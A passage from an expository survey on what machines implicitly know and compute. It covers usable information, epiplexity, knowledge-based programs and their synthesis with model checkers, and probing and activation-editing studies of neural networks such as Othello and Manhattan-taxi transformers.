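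One especially demanding knowledge base shows where the difficulty comes from. With 100 atomic sentences, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses that contain three different ones, each either plain or negated. Each clause gets a switch, and the knowledge base states that if the switch is on, the clause is true. A selection of these clauses is contradictory exactly when the knowledge base implies that at least one of the selected switches is off. "This switch is off, or that one is off, or …" is itself a clause, so asking whether the knowledge base implies a clause can settle whether any given selection is consistent, which is an NP-complete problem. A compact rewriting of this knowledge base with fast queries would therefore give fast answers to every problem of that kind and size. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if such rewritings existed for all sizes, the polynomial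 hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

Even unlimited time to compile would not help, because the prepared answers would not fit in a reasonable amount of memory. The result also covers a case that Chapman's reply to Ginsberg does not. The knowledge base with the switches is not an arbitrary function, since a few lines describe it completely, but it probably has no compact form that gives fast answers. The result is about all knowledge bases at once, though, and a particular one may compile well, as the lockers do.

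### Information that a limited predictor can use

These results classify queries as fast or slow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure in bits how much a limited predictor can get out of a state. Let X be the state and Y the quantity of interest. The analyst chooses a class V of predictors, for example all those that some piece of hardware can run. A predictor f in V receives a value x and returns a probability for each possible value of Y, written f[x](y). It can also make a prediction without seeing X, written f[∅](y). The penalty for a prediction is −log f[x](y), which is 0 if the predictor gave the true value a probability of 1, and one bit if it gave it a probability of one half. The definitions are then

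H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can approach without seeing X,

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average penalty they can approach when they see X,

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is the *usable information* from X to Y, or V-information. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

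In Stalnaker's machine, for example, components A and B indicate whether each of two numbers is odd, and the question is whether their sum is odd. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely, and V contains only predictors that take a weighted sum of the bits they see and convert it into a probability. Without A and B, the best prediction is 50%, with a penalty of one bit. No weighting of A and B improves on this, so the usable information is zero, even though A and B together determine the answer and the mutual information is one bit. Stalnaker's extra component C outputs 1 when A and B differ, so a predictor that also sees C can copy it. Adding C raises the usable information from zero to one bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged.

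Processing a state X can never increase its mutual information with Y. According to the *data processing inequality*, I(t(X);Y) is at most I(X;Y) for any function t, because anyone who has X could compute t(X), and mutual information ignores how much computation that takes. Usable information takes that computation into account. Suppose f is the best predictor in V for the processed state t(X). Applying t and then f gives a predictor for X with the same penalty. If V contains this combined predictor, the processing has not increased usable information. If it does not, the processing may have supplied a step that no predictor in V could perform.

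Xu and colleagues illustrate this with messages encrypted by RSA, which uses a public key that everyone knows. Given that key, the plain text and the ciphertext determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with anything an interceptor might want to predict, such as an opponent's plans. But the ciphertext has almost no usable information for a class V of ordinary language-processing functions, and decryption creates usable information. With a one-time pad, the ciphertext has zero mutual information and zero usable information without the key, and no processing of the ciphertext alone can raise either.

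The amount of usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. Suppose V contains only predictors that run in polynomial time, and factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. Then a pair of large prime codes carries far more usable information about its label, the product of the two primes, than the label carries about the codes.

If V contains all fast programs, it can overstate how much information is usable. For any particular RSA key, there is a fast program that has the private key written into it and decrypts every message. Because V contains this program, the ciphertext counts as fully usable, even though an interceptor has no feasible way to find the program. To avoid a similar difficulty, Halpern and colleagues defined algorithmic knowledge by the algorithm a machine actually runs. Usable information instead depends on what the best member of V could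 extract, which may be much more than the machine itself extracts.

Researchers can estimate usable information from samples by training predictors from V with and without X and comparing the penalties. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, if V is not too complex. This is a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate when X has many dimensions, as the activations of a neural network do. Researchers train small predictors called probes to read properties off such activations, and these probes can be understood as estimates of usable information.

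### Comparing states and valuing data

Later work has applied the measure to single cases, images and whole networks. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses *pointwise* usable information, which is how much seeing X reduces the penalty in a single case. Unlike the average, it can be negative. If the scanner misreads 3551 as 3599, a predictor that relies on labels will assign nearly all its probability to the wrong codes and incur a larger penalty than it would have without seeing X. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) rates images by how much a given class of observers can learn from them about a given task, so the same image can have different ratings for different observers.

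In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) ask when two neural networks represent the same thing. Researchers commonly test this by *stitching*, which means training a small converter that feeds the internal state of one network into the later layers of another. Almudévar and Ortega prove that training the converter amounts to minimising the usable information that the second network's state adds to the first's. Whether two states count as similar therefore depends on how powerful the converter is allowed to be. The test also has to run in both directions. In the locker example, a multiplier converts a robot's pair of codes into another robot's label, but converting the label back requires a factoring circuit. Almudévar and Ortega's example of a one-way conversion is a network layer that discards information. Neither state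 in the locker example has lost any information, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the computation each conversion requires.

All these measures require a quantity Y to predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement and measures how much structure a computationally limited observer can learn from data, whatever the later use. Any program that runs within a time limit and assigns probabilities to the data gives a way to describe the data. The total length of the description is the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's probabilities. For the program that makes this total smallest, the program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, and the remaining bits are the data's *time-bounded entropy*.

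A page of repeated characters has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because although a short program produced it, no observer without the secret seed can find a pattern in it in polynomial time. Text and photographs have more epiplexity. The order of the data also matters. If a file gives two large primes and then their product, the product adds no information for a limited observer. If the product comes first, the observer must also treat the primes as new information. In Shannon's theory, the total information is the same in either order.

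Finzi and colleagues use the distinction to explain how computation can create information. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the learning algorithm are short and determine everything that follows, so the trained network contains very little information by classical measures. This is another form of logical omniscience, since an observer with unlimited computation would work out every good move from the rules at once. A limited observer has to learn patterns of play and needs a large network to hold them.

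Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. They report that the estimates correlate with how well models do on tasks unlike their training data, and help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They also stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee performance on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

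*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn something new from a deterministic simulator because it receives only the simulated price paths and has to find their regularities within its compute budget. If the model also receives the simulator's code and has enough compute to run it, the epiplexity of the paths given that code can collapse. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, an observer that knows all the rules but lacks the time to simulate every cell can still gain from learning how the larger moving shapes behave.

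## How can a system be specified by what it must know?

A designer can often say what a machine must know before it acts, without having decided how the machine will store or compute that knowledge. For example, a computer on a network should acknowledge a message as soon as it knows that the message has arrived, however it finds this out. In the 1990s, Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced *knowledge-based programs* to express such requirements. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) describe a program of this kind as an endless loop over instructions of the form

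if φ do a,

where φ is a test of what the machine knows and a is an action. At each tick, the machine carries out an action whose test is true. If several tests are true, it may choose any of their actions.

"Know" has the implicit sense here, so the program doesn't mention sentences, registers or algorithms. Someone writing a knowledge-based program doesn't choose the registers, let alone stipulate what each register's values mean, as Rosenschein's designer had to. If engineers later replace a reliable network with one that loses messages, the instruction about acknowledgements stays the same, although the system may need different data to establish that a message has arrived.

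### A robot with an unreliable sensor

In a 1997 article on motion planning, Ronen Brafman, Jean-Claude Latombe, Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham applied the idea to a robot on a straight track. The robot starts at position 0 and moves right, one step at a time. At every tick it reads its position from a sensor that can be wrong by at most 1. It must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. A knowledge-based program for this task has two instructions:

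- if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt;
- if you do not know this, move.

Suppose that a command to move sometimes leaves the robot where it is, so the robot can't work out its position by counting commands. Suppose also that it never moves again once it halts, and that its local state is just the current sensor reading. The table shows which positions are compatible with each reading, first given the sensor alone and then for a robot that stops at the first reading of 3 or more.

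| Reading | Sensor alone | Robot that stops at the first reading of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

On its own, only a reading of 3 guarantees that the robot is in the right place. But at position 4 the sensor must show 3, 4 or 5, so a robot following the stopping rule will stop there if it has not already stopped. It never reaches position 5, so a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4.

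So the information a reading carries depends on the robot's program, as it did for the locker sensors. But here the dependence is circular. The robot may stop at a reading of 4 because it can't be at 5, and it can't be at 5 because it stops at readings of 4.

### None, one or several implementations

Fagin and colleagues dealt with the circularity by treating a knowledge-based program as a specification that an ordinary program may or may not meet. The ordinary program tests only the machine's own data, for example whether the reading is 3 or more. To check whether it meets the specification, an analyst collects all the ways things could go when the machine runs it, and evaluates the knowledge tests with these as the possible worlds. The ordinary program is an *implementation* if, at every moment in those worlds, it allows exactly the actions that the knowledge tests allow.

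"Stop at the first reading of 3 or more" passes this check, but so does a worse rule, "stop only if the reading is exactly 3". A robot that follows the worse rule might read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and then move on to position 5. Since it can reach 5, where the sensor may show 4, it can no longer know from a reading of 4 that it is in the right place, so it correctly keeps moving and never stops. Both rules implement the same knowledge-based program. Because whatever a machine knows is true, that program guarantees that the robot won't stop anywhere except 2, 3 or 4, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop.

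The worse rule fails if the robot's local state includes all its readings so far, one for each tick. If such a robot could reach position 5, there would be an earliest tick at which it could do so. One tick before, it would be at position 4 with a reading of 3, 4 or 5, which rules out positions 0 and 1. It could also rule out 5 and beyond, because no robot running the program could have got that far yet. It would therefore know that it was at 2, 3 or 4 and would stop before reaching 5. With this memory, the only implementation is to stop at the first reading of 3 or more.

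This is an instance of a general result that Huang and van der Meyden (2013) use in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*. If the machines always know the time and the knowledge tests don't refer to the future, there is exactly one implementation, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. The situations possible at time 0 determine what each machine knows then, and therefore what it does. Those actions determine which situations are possible at time 1, and so on.

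A program whose tests do refer to the future may have no implementation. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) describe two people, Alice and Bob, who have agreed on a picnic with wine and cheese but can't communicate beforehand. Each follows the same program: bring cheese if you know that there will be wine, and otherwise bring wine. An ordinary program that implemented this would settle what each of them brings, so both would know whether there would be wine. If there would be, both would bring cheese and there would be no wine. If there wouldn't be, both would bring wine. Both cases are contradictory, so no ordinary program can implement it.

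Huang and van der Meyden also extend the robot example to show how one knowledge-based program can suit different hardware. Robot A starts at 0 and moves right until it knows it is at position 2 or beyond. Robot B starts at 10 and moves left as long as it knows its next step can't take it into A. With perfect sensors, A stops at 2 and B at 3. If readings can be wrong by 1, A stops somewhere from 2 to 4 and B somewhere from 5 to 7. B has to stop at a reading of 6, because it might be at 5 while A is at 4.

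A never stops too early and B never drives into A, regardless of the sensors, and a designer can prove both facts without mentioning sensor readings. Other guarantees depend on the sensors. If A's sensor didn't work at all, A would never know that it had reached position 2, so it would keep going and might hit B.

### Deriving a program from a specification

Finding the right rule for one robot takes a few lines of arithmetic, but larger systems need an automatic method. Van der Meyden and Vardi study the general problem of *synthesis*. The input is a finite-state model of the environment and a specification in a logic of knowledge and time. The model describes what the agent observes in each state and how its actions change the state. The output should be a program that chooses actions based on the agent's observations so far and makes the specification true however the environment behaves.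 If no such program exists, the method should report this.

For a single agent, they reduce the problem to a search for a suitable tree. Each node is a sequence of observations the agent might make. Its label gives the actions the agent may take there, the states the environment could be in, and which parts of the specification would be true in each case. The labels must agree with one another. For instance, a label can count a fact as known only if the fact is true in every case the label lists. A finite automaton can check these conditions, and a standard algorithm determines whether any tree meets them. If one does, the algorithm also returns a program with finitely many states.

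This takes time exponential in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the specification, so a slightly longer specification can square the running time. Specifications that involve only time are already this hard in the worst case, even for an agent that observes everything, so knowledge is not what makes the problem so hard.

No algorithm can solve the problem in general when there are two agents that each observe only part of the environment. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner had proved this for specifications that mention only time. Exceptions include environments in which the agents communicate by broadcast.

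Van der Meyden and Vardi point out that knowledge tests let a designer require an agent to act *as soon as* it has enough information. A specification without such tests could still require the robot on the track to stop at 2, 3 or 4. Robot A would stop in an acceptable place if it waited for a reading of 4 or more, but it would violate its knowledge-based program, because at a reading of 3 it already knows that it may stop.

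### From knowing to saying

Van der Meyden and Vardi define what an agent knows by the complete record of its observations, but the program their method produces need not keep such a record. They illustrate the difference with a switch and a faulty light. The light is never on when the switch is off, but it may fail to come on when the switch is on. The agent sees only the light. It can flip the switch or leave it alone, and a switch left on may turn itself off at any time. The agent must always know whether the switch is on.

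If the switch starts on, the agent can meet this requirement by flipping it at every tick, so that it is on at ticks 0, 2, 4 and so on. The specification is then true of an agent that keeps the complete record, because the switch's position can be worked out by counting the observations. But a program that always flips the switch needs only one internal state, so the state of the machine running it carries no information about the switch.

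This doesn't matter if the designer cares only about behaviour, as with a robot that just has to stop in the right place. It does matter for a reactor controller that must know when radiation reaches a critical level so that it can alert an operator. Van der Meyden and Vardi's remedy is to require the machine to state what it knows:

1. The designer lists the facts that the machine's state should carry.
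2. For each fact, the designer gives the machine an extra output that asserts that it knows the fact.
3. The specification now also requires the machine to assert a fact at the next tick if, and only if, the complete record of observations establishes the fact now.

A machine's outputs depend on its internal state, so a machine that makes the right assertions must be in different states whenever the record establishes different facts from the list. Van der Meyden and Vardi prove that a finite-state program can meet the extended specification exactly when some finite-state program meets the original specification and has states that carry all the listed knowledge. For the switch, two alternating states are enough. The designer can remove the extra outputs after synthesis, and the states will still carry the knowledge.

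Once the outputs are in place, the listed facts are explicit knowledge, because the machine produces each assertion by a fixed procedure within one tick. This guarantee depends on having an exact model of the environment and building the machine to fit it, but researchers trying to elicit what a trained language model encodes have neither.

### Experiments with a model checker

A *model checker* is a program that tests whether a design meets a specification in every situation the design can reach. Several model checkers can test claims about knowledge, but until the 2010s people had to find implementations of knowledge-based programs by hand and could use the checkers only to confirm them. In a 2013 paper, Huang and van der Meyden extended one of them, MCK, to find implementations automatically. They limited the method to programs that run for a fixed number of steps, in which the machines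 know the time and the tests don't refer to the future. These limits ensure that each program has exactly one implementation.

The extended checker follows the steps of the uniqueness argument. It starts with the situations possible at time 0 and works out which observations make each knowledge test true. It replaces each test with a condition on those observations, runs the program for one step to get the situations possible at time 1, and repeats. MCK stores the sets of situations as ordered binary decision diagrams, which often stay small even when the sets are very large.

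One of their two test cases was the muddy children puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy, and they all answer at once. A child who sees no mud can answer "yes" in the first round. If two children are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead, hears that child answer "no" in the first round, and concludes in the second that they must be muddy too. In general, if k children are muddy, they first answer "yes" in round k. The knowledge-based program has only one instruction for each round: say "yes" if you know whether you are muddy, and otherwise say "no".

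MCK took 96 seconds to derive the implementation for eight children when the children's knowledge depended on all their past observations. It took 9 seconds in a version where they could see everything they needed in each round. DEMO, a checker that lists every situation separately and solves a closely related problem, took 9,995 seconds for eight children. With nine children, DEMO ran for more than ten hours.

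Remembering past observations slowed MCK down much more in the other test, in which three computers in a ring had to keep track of the highest-numbered one that had not crashed. When each computer's knowledge depended on the time and its present observations, MCK handled ten steps in 36 seconds. When it depended on all past observations, eight steps took over seven hours.

Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Synthesis for Epistemic Specifications with Observational Semantics*, removed the restriction to a single implementation, so MCK now finds every implementation for machines whose knowledge depends only on what they currently observe. Their example is a group of processes that share a resource, such as a printer, which only one may use at a time. A process may start using the resource exactly when it knows that no other process will be using it at the next tick. Every waiting process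 must eventually get its turn.

If the processes form a ring, each observes only its own bit, which starts at 0. When a process finishes, it flips its own bit and its neighbour's. MCK found a solution in which process 0 goes ahead when its bit is 0 and every other process goes ahead when its bit is 1, so permission passes round the ring like a token. The other solutions differ only in which process goes first. If every process can instead see what all the others are doing, there are six solutions for three processes, which also differ only in which process plays which role.

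To find all the solutions, MCK adds a true-or-false variable for each observation a process could make. The variable determines whether the process goes ahead on that observation. Each combination of values for these variables is a candidate rule, and MCK tests all the rules together. The number of variables can double with each extra bit that a process observes. MCK took about ten minutes for eight processes in a ring and over three minutes for three processes that could all see one another.

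A simpler method sometimes works. In *Synthesizing Strategies for Epistemic Goals by Epistemic Model Checking*, Huang and van der Meyden (2012) consider a searcher who must find out whether anyone is hiding in an area. If nobody is there, the searcher's moves determine what the searcher sees. The designer uses MCK to check the claim that a searcher who may move in any way never comes to know that the area is empty. If the claim is false, MCK returns a counterexample, a sequence of moves after which the searcher knows that the area is empty. The designer can use this sequence as the plan, because a searcher who repeats it either sees something that reveals a hider or ends up knowing that nobody is there. The designer finds the shortest plan by checking sequences of one move, then two, and so on.

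### Acting only if the machine knows

These tools work on small examples, but larger ones may be difficult. Huang and van der Meyden (2016) proved that determining whether a knowledge-based program has any implementation can be NP-hard when the environment is given as a complete list of states, even for one fixed, simple program with a single agent. If variables describe the states more compactly, as they usually do in practice, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time.

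Weakening the specification can make the problem easier. A knowledge-based program requires a machine to act if *and only if* it knows something. The proof that two processes never use the printer at once needs only the "only if" half, because if a process goes ahead only when it knows the printer will be free, the printer will be free whenever it does. A specification with just this half always has an implementation, because a machine that never acts satisfies it. The designer then needs a way to find implementations that act reasonably often.

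Huang and van der Meyden have the designer put the knowledge tests in order and settle them one at a time. The method evaluates the first test in a set of worlds large enough to include everything the finished system could do. Extra worlds can only reduce what a machine knows, so it will also know in the finished system anything it knows in the larger set, provided that the tests check only for the presence of knowledge, not its absence. Settling the first test removes some worlds, and the method evaluates the next test in those that remain.

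This solves the picnic problem. Suppose Alice's test comes first. Bob might still bring either item, so Alice doesn't know that there will be wine, and she brings it. Given that she does, Bob knows there will be wine and brings cheese. They don't need to talk, as long as both know whose test comes first. For the two robots, settling A's test before B's gives an implementation of the original knowledge-based program without changing either half.

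The method works less well for the single robot that must stop at 2, 3 or 4. It would start from worlds in which the robot may move or halt at any time, so the robot may be at 5 when the sensor shows 4. Only a reading of 3 then establishes that the robot is in the right place, so the method produces the worse rule, under which the robot can miss its target. Robot A avoids this problem only because its target has no far end. The better rule for the single robot depends on assuming in advance that the robot will follow it, and the method never assumes this.

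The method's running time depends on which larger set is used. The obvious choice is to include all the behaviours that the different ways of settling the remaining tests would produce, which makes the computation intractable. Huang and van der Meyden compare nine choices and identify two that come as close as possible to the original knowledge-based program while keeping the computation polynomial in the size of the environment.

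### Robots in continuous space

All these results assume an environment with finitely many states that changes in steps. Real robots move continuously, and each runs on its own clock. In *Knowledge in multi-robot systems*, Cignarale, Felber and Hummes Flores (2025) connect the logic of knowledge to models of such robots. They separate a robot's physical state, which changes continuously according to differential equations, from its memory, which changes at discrete moments. Each robot repeatedly looks at its surroundings, computes a new memory state and moves. Robots also have lights that others can see, and they use these lights both as memory and to communicate.

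The order of events affects what the robots know. If one robot looks just before another moves, it gets different information than if it looks just after. Cignarale and colleagues represent each possible order as a path through a space with one axis for each robot's local time, and they treat the set of allowed paths as a background constraint.

They then define tasks in terms of knowledge. Exploration, for example, means coming to know propositions that stand for regions of the space. They derive conditions on the robots' knowledge that are sufficient for exploring an area and for gathering close together. The conditions for gathering mirror those that allow computers in a network to agree on a value. A designer can use such conditions as a specification, but still has to find a program that meets them.

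### A test that the machine cannot compute in time

An implementation specifies what the machine does in every local state, but it may be very hard to compute. Huang and van der Meyden's 2013 paper cites van der Meyden's 1996 result that, for a machine that remembers all its observations, determining whether it knows a simple fact after n observations can be PSPACE-complete. Every known method for problems this hard takes exponential time in the worst case, so the machine may be unable to evaluate its test before it has to act, even though the test has exactly one correct answer.

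The courier robot shows how this happens. Suppose its program contains, for every prime c, the instruction "if you know that c is one of the codes, enter c". Once the robot has scanned a label, it implicitly knows both codes, so an implementation must enter one of them at the next tick. For four-digit labels, it can look the codes up in a stored table. For 600-digit labels, an implementation still exists as a mathematical function from labels to codes, but nobody knows how to build a machine that computes it in time. Requiring the robot to state the codes doesn't help, because it would have to factor the label first. If each instruction instead reads "enter c only if you know that c is one of the codes", the robot may take as long as it needs to find the codes, but it also may never look for them.

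A specification can instead take the limits of computation into account from the start. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, do this for people who supervise machines. In their model, an operator knows what the displays show and what they can infer from it using a small set of learned rules, with a limit on how many inferences they can make at a given moment. For example, a driver who sees 40 on the speedometer and has just passed a 25 sign can infer the risk of a speeding ticket. The operator's knowledge must be true and always sufficient to recognise when the system is doing something it should not. A design fails if it meets this standard only for an operator with unlimited powers of inference.

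For machines, the corresponding step is to test algorithmic knowledge, with instructions of the form "if your algorithm answers 'Yes' to φ, do a". Fagin, Halpern and colleagues include programs of this kind in their 1995 book. A machine can run such a program as written because it can compute each test. But the program no longer requires the machine to act as soon as its state determines that φ is true. The designer has to show separately that the algorithm will answer "Yes" early enough, and no known algorithm would do so for the courier robot with 600-digit labels.

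## What do trained neural networks encode about the state of the world?

Rosenschein's designer decided what each register should mean, and a compiler built a circuit to match, but a neural network is trained instead. It is a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network produces good outputs, such as accurate predictions of the next word of a text. The intermediate numbers that the layers compute from a particular input are the network's *activations*, and they make up most of its local state. Researchers have to discover any correlations between patterns of activations and facts about the world, because no designer specified them.

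Most of the networks in this section are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words, parts of words or other symbols) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream* for each position, and each layer adds its results to this list.

### Reading a property with a probe

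Researchers usually find out what a network encodes by training a probe. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small model, the probe, to predict the property from those activations alone, and test it on new inputs.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the probe may have done most of the computation needed to extract it. For example, a powerful enough probe could recover the codes from the courier robot's register, but only by doing the factoring itself. Accuracy therefore reflects usable information, which depends on the probe as well as the network.

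Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They used probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a randomly chosen part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

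| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear (a weighted sum of the activations for each label) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. The comparison also affects conclusions about where a network encodes something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

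*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The control task gives a word the same label every time, even a word like "love", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for the task therefore only memorises each word's label, and the task doesn't resemble natural language.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the specific shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the true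 labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 main cases. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, they led by an average of about 0.28 when the model was Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 when it was Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Editing the activations

Even a selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The robot that stores the codes in a log no routine reads would pass every test described so far, and so would Flint's computer case. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers edit the activations so that the probe would read a different value, then check whether the network's output changes to match.

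Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a 64-square board. The network never received a picture of the board, but probes could read the color and position of the tiles from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a white tile on e4 instead of a black one, the network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there.

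Chalmers relates probes and edits to two principles in philosophical theories of mental content. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about under the relevant conditions, such as those of training, and probes test for this information. The other is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes, and edits test for these effects. Many philosophers now think a full theory needs both principles.

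Edits can also mislead about how a model stores a fact. Chalmers describes experiments that altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised visitors to the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit affected more than one sentence. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something that affects many outputs, but this was not a single record that the model uses whenever the fact is relevant.

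### The beliefs of an ideal observer

Researchers who generate the training data can work out exactly what a network would need to keep track of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, fixed probabilities determine which token it emits and which state it moves to next. An observer sees only the tokens.

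Their simplest example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who knows the process but not its starting point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it could be the regular 1 or a random bit, and the regular 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the regular 0. If the second token is a 0, the regular 0 and the regular 1 are equally likely to come next.

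Each of these assignments of probabilities is a *belief state*. If η is the present belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief state after token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

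Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after "0, 1" the process always emits its random bit next, so the token after that is certain to be 0. After "1, 0", the token after next is 1 with probability 3/4. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference and predict worse one step later.

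A transformer's input is the whole sequence, so its state as a whole determines the ideal observer's belief state even before training. Shai and colleagues asked whether training makes it possible to compute the belief state from the activations with a linear formula. For a process with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one hidden state. The final layer of their transformer had 64 activations at each position, and they used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the true belief states. The activations projected onto this plane reproduced the fractal.

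The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the regression was fitted to 20% of the inputs and checked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief state went with which input made the regression map every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from just any activations.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. Another researcher had built a transformer by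 hand that solves this task without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require the linear layout that training produced.

These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For a board game or a natural language, a belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, which means the network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so their results don't show that the transformer computes new belief states from old ones.

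### A street map that the turns do not reveal

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged networks mainly by their outputs. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks were trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths from maps with slightly altered distances, and some on random walks.

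All of these networks did well on the usual tests of whether a network has learned the map. Their top predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of cases. But legal moves are weak evidence of this learning. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of the game Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a player may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move on more than 99% of boards without keeping any information about the board.

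The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two different states of a minimal finite automaton differ in which sequences of moves can follow, but the shortest sequence that separates them may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two better tests that look at continuations of many moves, and the true map scores 1 on both. The *compression* test takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

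| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one. The researchers then tested detours by replacing some of each network's choices with random legal turns. Replacing 1% of the shortest-path network's choices reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced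 valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its choices were replaced.

Later work disputes how much of this is due to errors in the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task. It also uses test journeys that don't require planning further ahead than the training routes did, so planning failures are less likely to be mistaken for errors in the map.

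In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the large random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in activation space that represents the intersection. Using these directions, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

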